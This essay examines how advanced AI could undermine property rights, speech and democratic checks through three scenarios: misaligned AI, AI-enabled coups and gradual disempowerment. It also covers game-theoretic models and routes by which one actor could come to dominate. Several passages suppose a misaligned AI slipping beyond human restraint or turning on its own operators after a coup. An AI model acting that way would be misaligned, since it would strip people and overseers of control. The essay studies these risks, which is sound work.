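# How Advanced AI Could Erode Property Rights, Free Speech and Democratic Government

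## What the scenarios claim, and the terms needed to judge them

Property rights, freedom of speech and democratic government depend on people to carry out the law. A house belongs to its owner because a registrar keeps the record, a judge will rule against a squatter and police officers will remove him. For about twenty years, a small number of philosophers, historians and AI researchers have asked what would happen to such rights if machines could do these jobs and most others in the economy and the armed forces. They worry that whoever controlled the machines, or the machines themselves, could then ignore everyone else's rights or leave them in law without effect.

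### The argument in its strongest form

The argument has three steps:

1. A right protects its holder only where other people enforce it, or can make its violation costly.
2. Anyone who wants to rule needs large numbers of people to fight, administer, produce and pay tax, and those people can refuse.
3. AI able to do all that work would end the need for them, and their refusal would then stop nothing.

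Dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers as much as presidents do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that this dependence spreads power through society whether or not the ruler likes it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Whoever runs an enterprise of that size has to convince the people in it that their work is at least acceptable.

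80,000 Hours argues that today's checks and balances suit a world that runs on human labour and in which no actor is vastly more capable than the rest. If neither condition still held, courts and parliaments might still meet but be unable to impose a decision that the most powerful company or country disliked. Strikes and uprisings, the traditional last resort, would also fail, because the people taking part would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force that anyone feared.

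The scenarios claim that people would keep their rights only as long as a ruler who did not need them allowed it, and that they would have no remedy if the ruler changed course. This is not a prediction that anyone will seize houses or jail reporters. Such a ruler might still be generous, and 80,000 Hours allows that most people could end up materially better off than the very richest are now. The claim is harder to refute than a forecast of tyranny, but it also proves less, since a person can accept it and still doubt that anyone will gain that much power. Very good AI does not automatically put its owner in charge of a country, as 80,000 Hours concedes, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Competition between AI companies might put equally strong systems in many hands. AI might also turn out less powerful than its developers expect. So most of the dispute is over the third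 step: whether AI would replace nearly everyone whose refusal to cooperate matters, and whether a few people would control that AI.

### Rights on paper and power in fact

A property right is a claim, enforceable in court against other people and the state, to use a thing, keep others away from it, and sell it or give it away. In law, expropriation is the compulsory taking of property, even with compensation, as when a government takes a field for a road and pays the farmer the market price. The worry about AI is expropriation without fair payment. A speech protection is a rule that stops the authorities from blocking or punishing what people say and publish. A check is anything that deters or prevents abuse of power, such as a court, an election, a strike or a refused order. A check is democratic when it works through voters or people who answer to them, as when a legislature rejects a budget.

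The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 has articles on property, expression and elections. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) cites it, together with two United Nations covenants of 1966, as evidence of international agreement that individuals should have substantial rights and power. The paper adds that China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and that the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Even ratification is weak evidence of what will happen when a citizen needs a treaty's protection, so discussing that requires a second pair of terms.

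A formal right is a right as it stands in the law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Effective power, which political economists call de facto power, is the ability to get one's way through force, money, labour or organisation. Suppose a woman pays a builder £5,000 in advance for a new roof and he never turns up. She sues and wins, but by then the builder has emptied his account and moved away, and the bailiffs find nothing worth taking. Her judgment is valid, but she will never see the money. The rest of the legal system still works in her case, and the builder had to evade it. In the AI scenarios, nearly all rights become unenforceable at once, and whoever violates them has no need to evade the law.

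Bargaining power is what a group can withhold or threaten to obtain concessions. Nurses, for example, have it because hospitals close without them. A dominant actor is a person, group, state, company or AI system that no coalition of others can restrain. This definition is hard to meet because it includes coalitions. The richest person alive does not meet it, since a government can tax or arrest him, and 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1%. An actor could, however, become dominant within one country without being able to control others.

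### Who ends up on top

Writers on the subject disagree about who or what would hold the power that everyone else lost. Their answers fall into three scenarios, which would have quite different effects on ordinary people, such as a homeowner who has paid off her mortgage, a journalist who investigates government contracts, and a voter who wants the present government out.

#### A misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In this scenario, one such system, or several working together, becomes so much more capable than people that no human institution can restrain it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs could keep property rules among themselves and leave humans out. The article appears on the site If Anyone Builds It, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

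In these scenarios, the homeowner's deed stays in the land registry until an AI tries to take the land, and then no police force can stop it. The journalist may publish whatever he likes because his readers have no power to change anything. The voter helps to elect a government that has no power.

#### A small group that commands AI

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Forethought thinks that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

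The homeowner probably keeps her house unless she offends the new rulers. The journalist is in the most danger of the three, since the rulers can use AI to monitor his calls, find his sources and suppress his articles. The voter may still get an election, but if the rulers annul the result, no human soldier or official could stop them by refusing to cooperate.

#### No one in particular

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, without any seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In the strict sense, the scenario has no dominant actor. Companies, ministries and media outlets hand work to AI because their rivals do, and eventually nobody can turn these institutions back towards what people want.

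The homeowner loses her wage, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy, and she eventually sells because she cannot afford to stay, though no one takes her title from her. The journalist publishes without censorship, but into a flood of machine-made material. The voter chooses freely between parties, but whichever wins will run a state that lives on taxes from AI profits and has little to gain from pleasing her.

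#### Where the scenarios run together

A real case might fit more than one of these categories. Forethought describes a group that stages a successful coup using AI systems it doesn't realize are misaligned, and the systems later push the group aside. 80,000 Hours tells a story in which a fictional company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council with its security software and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the company's executives could take over openly but see no need to. This would look like drift to voters, but not to the executives.

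The distinction still matters because a remedy for one scenario can fail in another. If engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its operators intend, that would greatly reduce the risk from misaligned AI. That alone would do nothing to prevent a coup, since the plotter needs an AI that faithfully obeys its operator. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because every system could serve its user well while the economy and the state as a whole stopped depending on people.

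### From the singleton to the works of 2025

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of the dominant actor in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including who pays tax and who holds which land. A singleton could be good or bad. A democratic world republic would count as one, and a good singleton might end arms races. Under a bad one, people would have no neighbouring state to flee to or copy, and with good enough surveillance the regime might never fall. Bostrom and colleagues later noted that automated security could let a regime survive without support from either the public or the wider elite.

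The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) brought the argument to general readers in *The Atlantic*. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* suggested that people who lose their economic value may then lose their political power, perhaps behind a facade of free voting. Harari thought a machine rebellion unlikely, and feared AI because it would probably always obey its masters.

Each of the three scenarios received a full treatment in 2025: *Gradual Disempowerment* in January, *AI-Enabled Coups* in April, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September. The 80,000 Hours overview, which uses figures from September 2025, covers coups, economic change and manipulation together. In the opposing literature, Guive's *The case for AI property rights* argues that even AIs strong enough to rob people would have reasons to leave property alone. By 2026, outside researchers were measuring how much AI was speeding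 up AI development at one leading company, which bears on how far ahead of the rest a single developer could get.

### How capable the AI would have to be

The misaligned-AI scenario makes the strongest assumption, that AI systems will be so far beyond human intelligence that people have nothing to threaten them with or offer in trade. Forethought's coup scenario assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber attack. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The April 2025 report described these capabilities as far beyond the systems of its day. Gradual disempowerment requires no sudden jump in capability and can begin once AI is good enough and cheap enough for employers to use in place of workers. However, people lose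 their influence only once machines compete with them in almost every social role.

All three scenarios therefore end at or near full automation, where machines can do all economically and militarily important work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. In the same survey, the even-odds date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. Some of that gap may come from the wording of the questions. To the extent that the gap is real, the later date is more relevant for rights, because a soldier's refusal to follow orders still matters until a machine has actually replaced the soldier. However, a coup would require automating far fewer than all occupations.

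The systems of November 2026 meet none of these assumptions, and observers disagree about how quickly they are getting closer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the testing nonprofit METR, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The gains are strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A separate METR investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found benchmark scores rising at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, with human researchers still in control of the work, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up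 its own development?* Benchmarks may overstate what the systems can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI does far worse on messy work inside those companies. Physical work lags further behind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which is useful in a factory but far from what replacing an infantryman would require. The same article reports that Anthropic overtook Google at the top of a widely cited ranking that month, so no developer yet has a clear lead among public models, though METR found that the fastest progress at Anthropic came from models the company had not released.

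## Why people with power keep to the rules

A government has more soldiers and weapons than any of its citizens and could usually take what it wanted from them. Yet many governments repay their debts, obey their courts and leave office when they lose an election. Political economists, who study how politics and economic interests shape each other, have mostly tried to explain this by what rulers would lose if they didn't. If they are right, AI endangers rights to the extent that it lets rulers violate them without losing anything.

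### Kings whom Parliament could remove

A king who borrows money has an incentive to keep it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) asks what would make him repay. Part of the answer is reputation, since a king who cheats his lenders this year may find none next year. But a king won't worry much about his future credit if he is fighting a war he may not survive, or if he has found money elsewhere. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

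The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were always short of money. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, and many bankruptcies followed.

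English law already forbade some of the ways the Stuart kings raised money, but their subjects had no effective power to enforce their formal rights. The common-law courts had ruled against the Crown's sale of monopolies, and Parliament banned the practice by statute in 1624. The Crown evaded both the rulings and the statute, which it could do as long as it did not depend on Parliament for revenue. It also dismissed two chief justices who had ruled against it.

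That changed in 1688. The Crown had rewritten the charters of many boroughs to shut out the opposition party, the Whigs. Those boroughs elected 104 members of Parliament in the mid-1680s, and only one was a Whig. James II then turned on his own supporters too, and they joined the Whigs to remove him in the Glorious Revolution. Under the new settlement the king needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will.

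North and Weingast give two reasons why the new king, William III, kept to these terms. His opponents could credibly threaten to remove him, because Charles I and James II had both lost the throne within living memory. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France in return for accepting limits on his power.

Lenders responded, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Some economic historians point out that rates did not fall straight after 1688, and argue that English property had long been secure. So the figures don't prove that the Revolution made property safe. They better support the narrower claim that lenders believed the promises of a king because others could remove him.

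The threat of removal depended on military strength as well as law. North and Weingast think the opposition of the 1640s would probably have failed if the English Crown had kept a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did. They also give reasons why Parliament, once supreme, did not seize people's property as the king had. One is that the central administration that carried out royal confiscations had ceased to exist in 1641, and many interests would have opposed building a new one. A government that could automate its administration would not need to recruit officials, and its opponents would have less time to object.

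### Why citizens have to act together

A ruler rarely takes from everyone at once. He can take from one group and hope that the others will not risk anything to defend it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) therefore treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist a violation together. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) reduces the problem to a sovereign and two citizens.

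The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Weingast. Groups A and B each have an income of 10 a year after tax, and the ruler lives on taxes of 5. He can take nothing more, or he can take another 4 from A. Each group then decides whether to challenge him, for example by a tax strike or an uprising. Challenging him costs a group 1. If only one group challenges him, it fails. If both do, a new ruler replaces him and A gets its 4 back. The table covers the case where the ruler takes from A, and each cell gives the year's result for the ruler, A and B, in that order.

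| | B stays out | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 9, 6, 10 | 9, 6, 9 |
| **A challenges** | 9, 5, 10 | 0, 9, 9 |

A would spend 1 and recover nothing if it resisted alone, but would recover 4 for the same 1 if B helped. B has lost nothing, though, and if there were no next year, it would rather keep its 10 than spend 1 helping A. A would then not resist either, and the ruler would succeed.

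B's calculation changes if the same situation comes up every year. Suppose A and B help each other only as long as neither has let the other down. If B stays out now, A will stay out later, and the ruler will be free to take 4 from B as well. B would save 1 today but lose 4 every year after that, so it challenges the ruler unless it cares very little about the future. The ruler foresees that taking from A would leave him with 0 instead of the 5 he has now, so he leaves A alone. Respect for property is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

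The same payoffs also allow a much worse equilibrium. If each group expects the other not to resist, neither does, and the ruler robs them every year. Which equilibrium a country ends up in depends on what people expect of one another. A constitution can help by defining in advance which acts count as violations. People also need to be able to tell each other that they would resist, which is one reason free speech matters to property owners. Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply the idea to officials. If human rights laws are widely known, an administrator who receives an abusive order can better predict whether colleagues will carry it out.

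A clever ruler will try to split the groups. He could give B 2 of the 4 he takes from A, which would leave him with 7 and B with 12. If B trusted the arrangement to last, it would have no reason to help A. James II instead made the mistake of turning on the people who had stood by while he excluded the Whigs. Weingast's American example, which the economics website Econlib quotes, is the election of 1800. Enough supporters of the governing Federalists agreed with Thomas Jefferson that their party was abusing its powers, and they voted President John Adams out.

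### When even a joint challenge fails

If the ruler can survive a challenge by both groups, one cell of the table changes from 0, 9, 9 to 9, 5, 9. He keeps his office and the 4 that he took, and each group has spent 1 for nothing.

A now does better by staying out whatever B does, since 6 is more than 5, and so does B, since 10 is more than 9. Repeating the game no longer helps, because A's promise to help B next year is worthless to B if their combined effort cannot restore anything. The ruler takes from A, since 9 is more than 5, and can take from B as well without paying for its silence. Respect for property is no longer an equilibrium, even though neither the law nor the citizens' opinion of it has changed. In these terms, a dominant actor is one for whom every possible coalition faces this second version of the table.

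Even a partial change can matter. If a joint challenge succeeds with probability *q*, the ruler can expect 9 × (1 − *q*) from taking A's property, which exceeds his honest income of 5 when *q* is below 4/9, or about 44%. If group A could count on B to join, it would gain by fighting whenever *q* is above 25%. When *q* is between 25% and 44%, the ruler has reason to take A's property and A has reason to resist, so a gradual loss of bargaining power could lead to open conflict before it led to submission.

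Ertürk argues in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that a ruler's threats are believable when they are easy to carry out, and that elites, such as large landowners or business leaders, can make them hard to carry out by refusing together to comply. If machines could carry out the threats without anyone's cooperation, that refusal would hinder the ruler much less. Marletta similarly argues in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* that constitutions stop coordinating behaviour once political actors no longer expect to gain by complying.

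### Why elites gave other people the vote

Weingast's game is about rights that people already have. In a 2000 article and their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why a rich minority that controlled the state would ever share that control. They argue that it did so to avoid revolution. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for democracy, cites their work for the view that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany widened the vote to prevent unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 electoral reform, reportedly described his purpose as "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

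The simplest version of their model has two quantities. The rich receive a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ of it. The poor have 1 − θ if they stay at home. If they revolt, they take over everything that survives, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply θ > μ.

In words, the poor gain from a revolt if the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy.

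Elites who face a threat of revolt can buy off the poor, use force or give up some control of the state. Money alone may not work, because protests eventually end and the rich can then cancel the payments. The poor know this in advance. Extending the vote is a more believable concession because it gives poorer people a say over taxes in later years, after the protests have ended. So in the model, elites extend the vote when the poor would gain from revolt, when nobody would believe a promise of future payments, and when repression would leave elites worse off than democracy.

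Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they still needed help from NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the theory answer that citizens don't need to be able to win, as long as defeating them would badly hurt the rulers. Gun ownership is also a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, since workers can wreck an economy without guns. Von Knebel gives more weight to elites' need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers. The disagreement matters less to the argument about AI than it seems, because those explanations also depend on rulers needing large numbers of people.

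### How AI could change the motive and the means

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. If machines did more of the work and a few people owned the machines, the labour share would fall and θ would rise. That would give more people a reason to revolt, but automated police and soldiers would make a revolt less likely to succeed.

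This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine. National income is 100, a revolt destroys half of it, and rebels who fail end up with nothing. The last column shows how much the rich, if they did not use force first, would have to pay to make revolt no better than staying at home.

| | Income of the poor | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected income from revolt | Payment needed |
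|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Labour share falls | 20 | 100% | 50 | 30 |
| Force is automated too | 20 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| Wages almost vanish | 1 | 10% | 5 | 4 |

With human soldiers and a lower labour share, the poor are in a strong position. The rich have 80. They would keep 50 if they conceded 30, but only 40 if they put down the revolt at a cost of 40, so they concede. If machines reduced the cost of repression to 5, the rich would keep 75 by repressing, and they would do so. Von Knebel, drawing on the political scientist Carles Boix, adds that concession becomes less attractive as inequality grows, because the rich expect to lose more once poor people can vote on taxes.

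In the last row, the poor have so little to lose that a revolt with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth attempting, and the rich have to pay them something again. But the payment depends on how dangerous the poor are, not on what they need or how rich the country has become. If the chance were 1%, a revolt would be worth only 0.5, less than the 1 they already have, and the payment would fall to zero. A ruler who faces a small but permanent threat might also prefer a steady allowance to elections. People could trust the allowance to continue because the threat behind it would still be there next year.

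The order in which AI replaces workers therefore matters a great deal. If it replaced office workers well before soldiers and police, many people would for a time have a strong motive to demand a share of the gains and still have the means to do so. In democracies they could start by voting for it. If a government automated its forces first, that period might never come. Robots currently lag behind software, so office workers may well be replaced first, but voters might not use the period, and it might not last long.

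### People who have rights but no leverage

Bargaining power cannot be the whole explanation, because many people have rights but no such power. A retired teacher keeps her rights even though she cannot go on strike. A man with severe brain damage cannot work, fight or organise a protest, but taking his money is still a crime. King Charles III lives in palaces that Parliament could take from him by passing a law.

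The usual explanation is that people with leverage protect those without it. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and today's workers expect to be pensioners themselves. A disabled man may have a sister who pays taxes and would make trouble if he were mistreated, and everyone else knows an accident could put them in his position. A monarch without power threatens nobody, and many voters like having one. William III's position was more secure, because North and Weingast stress that the settlement of 1689 did not reduce him to a figurehead. The Crown lost power only later.

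Self-interest can also protect people whom nobody in particular cares about. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, argues that citizens who abandon the law whenever it is inconvenient lose the ability to rely on one another when they need to. If the game above had a third group, C, whose help was useless, A and B might still resist when the ruler robbed C, because each would take the other's failure to act as a sign that their agreement had lapsed. Resisting would cost each of them 1 and preserve an agreement that saves them 4 a year.

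This reply answers the objection to the theory, but it offers little reassurance about the AI scenarios. Pensioners are safe because workers, voters and soldiers can protect them. If those people lost their leverage, pensioners would lose their protectors too, and everyone would be in C's position with no A or B to help. The Jews of thirteenth-century England show what can happen when a group's safety depends on its usefulness to the ruler, the ruler finds a substitute, and no one powerful objects.

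In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe makes a related criticism of this whole family of theories. He argues that they explain institutions through voluntary exchange and mutual gain, and treat power as peripheral. That approach is reasonable for a king and a parliament who each have something the other wants, but it is less informative about people who have nothing to offer, and full automation could put most of the population in that group.

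### Norms and legitimacy

The reply about protectors is also incomplete, because it explains why voters can protect a disabled man but not entirely why they want to. Many of them have no disabled relatives and never think about their own chances of an accident, but would still be appalled if the state robbed him.

Many researchers think that attitudes about fairness and legitimacy influence behaviour independently of self-interest. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) reviews the evidence. In experiments across many cultures, people dividing money tend to prefer fair divisions, and they will punish bad behaviour even at a cost to themselves. Work by the psychologist Tom Tyler shows that people are more likely to obey legal rules if they believe the rules are fair to them. The Federalist voters of 1800 are another example. They gave up their party's hold on the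 presidency because they thought the party had used its powers illegitimately, which is hard to explain as a calculation about the next election.

Hadfield and Weingast object that such accounts do not explain where the preference for fairness comes from. The evidence also concerns ordinary people more than rulers. Someone who turns down an unfair split of a few pounds in a laboratory might behave differently if they controlled a treasury and an army. In Hadfield and Weingast's own account, ordinary citizens enforce the law by withdrawing cooperation from those who break it or by damaging their reputations. This requires a shared, public standard of what deserves punishment. Citizens will coordinate on that standard only if it has qualities that people associate with good law, such as clarity, stability and openness.

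Myerson, an economist at the University of Chicago, also combines the two approaches. He argues that when several equilibria are possible, a shared idea of justice can lead even selfish people to the same one. In the original table, a common belief that kings must not steal could move A and B from mutual distrust to mutual defence. But once a joint challenge is bound to fail, only one equilibrium is left, so ideas of justice can no longer affect which one people reach. Norms can then protect people only by changing what the powerful want, or which of their orders people and machines are willing to carry out.

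There is little historical evidence that rulers restrain themselves. North and Weingast write that they have "very seldom" observed a ruler make his promises credible by consistently behaving well without outside constraint. But they attribute this largely to the strain of paying for wars and government, which eventually drove rulers to break their agreements. A ruler with a highly productive automated economy would feel much less of that strain. He would have less reason than James I to cheat his lenders, but he might still want to silence a critic or clear a village for a data centre, and no one could stop him.

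## How one actor could come to dominate

A ruler can safely ignore other people's rights once no group of people, however large, can remove him. No company, government or AI system is in that position today, so anyone who predicts that one will dominate has to explain how. Writers on the subject describe four main routes: a growing technical lead, economies of scale, control of systems that others depend on, and government backing for a few firms. A seizure of the state by force could follow any of them.

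### A lead that widens

AI companies employ researchers to find better ways of building AI. If AI could do that research, each improved system could help build the next, and progress would accelerate. This acceleration is often called an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours thinks the first developer to automate its research might gain a lasting advantage, even if competitors later automated theirs.

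MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* why the acceleration could be sharp. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power behind leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Improvements made after the main training run add roughly another threefold gain a year. Together, the effective resources behind the best models grow more than 30-fold a year. Once machines did as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

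MacAskill and Moorhouse also show that a leader can pull away from a rival who follows the same growth path a little later. Suppose that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*^*n*), and that the leader is one period ahead. The leader's economy is then e^((*t*+1)^*n* − *t*^*n*) times the size of the follower's. This ratio stays constant when growth is steady (*n* = 1), but rises over time when growth accelerates, as with *n* = 2, where it equals e^(2*t*+1).

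| Time | Leader's size relative to follower, steady growth | Leader's size relative to follower, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1,097 |

The follower is never more than one period behind, but in the right-hand column it soon becomes insignificant compared with the leader. This happens only while growth keeps accelerating. If the leader ran into physical limits and slowed down, the follower would start to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, and 80,000 Hours accepts that automated research may have only a weak effect on the speed of AI development.

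METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark gains at Anthropic, which gives some idea of the current effect. If a company started six months ahead of a rival and then progressed 1.9 times as fast, after a year its lead would equal about 17 months of the rival's work. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much, Anthropic is no further ahead of them in time than before.

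### Why cheap copies could prevent a monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay a second set of pipes.

AI seems to fit this description. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs little, so a single developer could spread its training costs over every user in the world. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds significant economies of scale and scope in the industry, but also fierce competition among the leaders. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman) finds concentration at several levels of the industry. A popular product might also collect more data from its users, improve faster, and so attract more users.

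Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite an estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, cost about $1 billion to train, in a year when the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that imitators can spend far less than leaders. GPT-4 cost OpenAI about $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now reuse what DeepSeek learned.

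Two factors help the imitators. First, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. Second, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computation, so a company with a much smaller budget can still get fairly close to the leader.

Goldstein and Salib think user data matters much less than it did. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on millions of customers. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models because one writes better code and the other is better at mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google looked like the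 obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had money, data centres and the design on which today's language models rest.

Recent figures give this argument some support. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the best model at some time in the past two or three years. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 7 September 2026, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic led alone with 58. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, scored about 46, according to its maker, Xiaomi. Goldstein and Salib estimate that such models lag the best ones by around six months. Index points don't convert into months, so the scores can't confirm that estimate, but the gap is noticeable.

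A six-month lag matters little to a customer waiting for a cheaper chatbot, but it could matter a great deal to a government whose defences against hacking are six months behind an attacker's capabilities. As the table above shows, the difference in what the two sides can do can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

AI companies could be powerful even in a competitive market. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins at around 1%, so each earns a profit of $100 billion, about as much as the most profitable technology companies earn today. They have no monopoly power, but Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful. The four companies would limit one another while they remained rivals, but if they agreed on a political demand, their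 low margins would not protect anyone else.

### Chips, data centres and energy

Even if many companies compete to sell AI models, a monopoly could exist elsewhere in the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib treat chips and cloud computing as separate markets, and concede that both look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. ASML of the Netherlands dominates the market for machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates advanced chip manufacturing. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, had $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, Fortune reported. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

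Those sums show how much it costs to compete at the largest scale, but they don't measure anyone's market share. Nvidia also has competitors, including AMD, Intel and Google, which makes its own chips. The supply chain runs through several countries, so for now no company or government controls all of it. An actor that did could decide who else can build advanced AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how an actor with a temporary technical lead might try to become dominant. It could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations before others realised how valuable they were. It could file patents on a huge scale, or build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law on ownership is unclear. By the time rivals had the same software, they might have nowhere to run it. These plans depend on governments honouring the leader's contracts and patents, which a threatened government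 might refuse to do.

80,000 Hours goes further and considers it possible, but speculative, that a company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If an actor with 1% of world output grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 5%, it would have to keep up that lead for about 13 years to reach half of world output and 26 years to reach 99%. Other countries would have plenty of time to tax it, copy it or stop trading with it. They would have much less time if AI made the leader's economy double every few months, though no known economy has grown that fast.

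### Carvalho's "AI complex"

Governments might also choose to help a few firms get ahead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Carvalho, gives the fullest account of this possibility. Carvalho argues that Western governments fear losing to China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care, so they will not slow AI down. Carvalho expects them instead to free AI companies from restrictions on land use and energy, and from some copyright and privacy laws.

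The state then becomes more involved. It helps pay for development, and it may restrict competition, because a government that wants the most capable model possible will prefer a few strong developers to many firms with cheaper products. It also has to provide security, because a trained model is a large collection of numbers that a foreign spy could copy, and advanced models might help design new weapons that no government would want to leave in private hands. Eventually the AI companies merge with the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and their contractors into what Carvalho calls the "AI complex". On this account, early signs include a doubling of the US Defense Department's AI research funding between 2020 and 2024, and Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture announced at the White House in January 2025.

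The complex then absorbs its suppliers and customers. Government backing lets it borrow cheaply, so it can buy land, energy companies and chip makers. Other firms want to join because they would get lighter regulation and better security. Customers who stay outside face what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a supplier raises its price after the buyer has committed. Suppose a haulage company dismisses its dispatchers, reorganises its depots around one AI system, and saves £10 million a year. The supplier can then raise its annual fee by almost £10 million, since the company would lose more by going back to its old way of working.

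A competing supplier could offer the haulage company a better deal, but Carvalho argues that the leading AI firms might find it easy to collude if the government had limited their number and exempted them from some competition law. The argument therefore depends on state backing, without which the hold-up problem would be much less serious.

The last step is coercion. If AI does most of a country's office work, its supplier can stop that work by withdrawing the service, which Carvalho compares to calling a national strike. The supplier could also cut off a single company or critic, or provide a slightly worse service without saying so. A newspaper might find that its AI research tool kept missing documents about one minister, but have no way to prove that anyone had tampered with it.

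Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and says it could happen without a conspiracy, through a series of steps that each seem sensible. Other work suggests a plausible motive. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, warns that such monopolies could become powerful enough to steer their own regulation.

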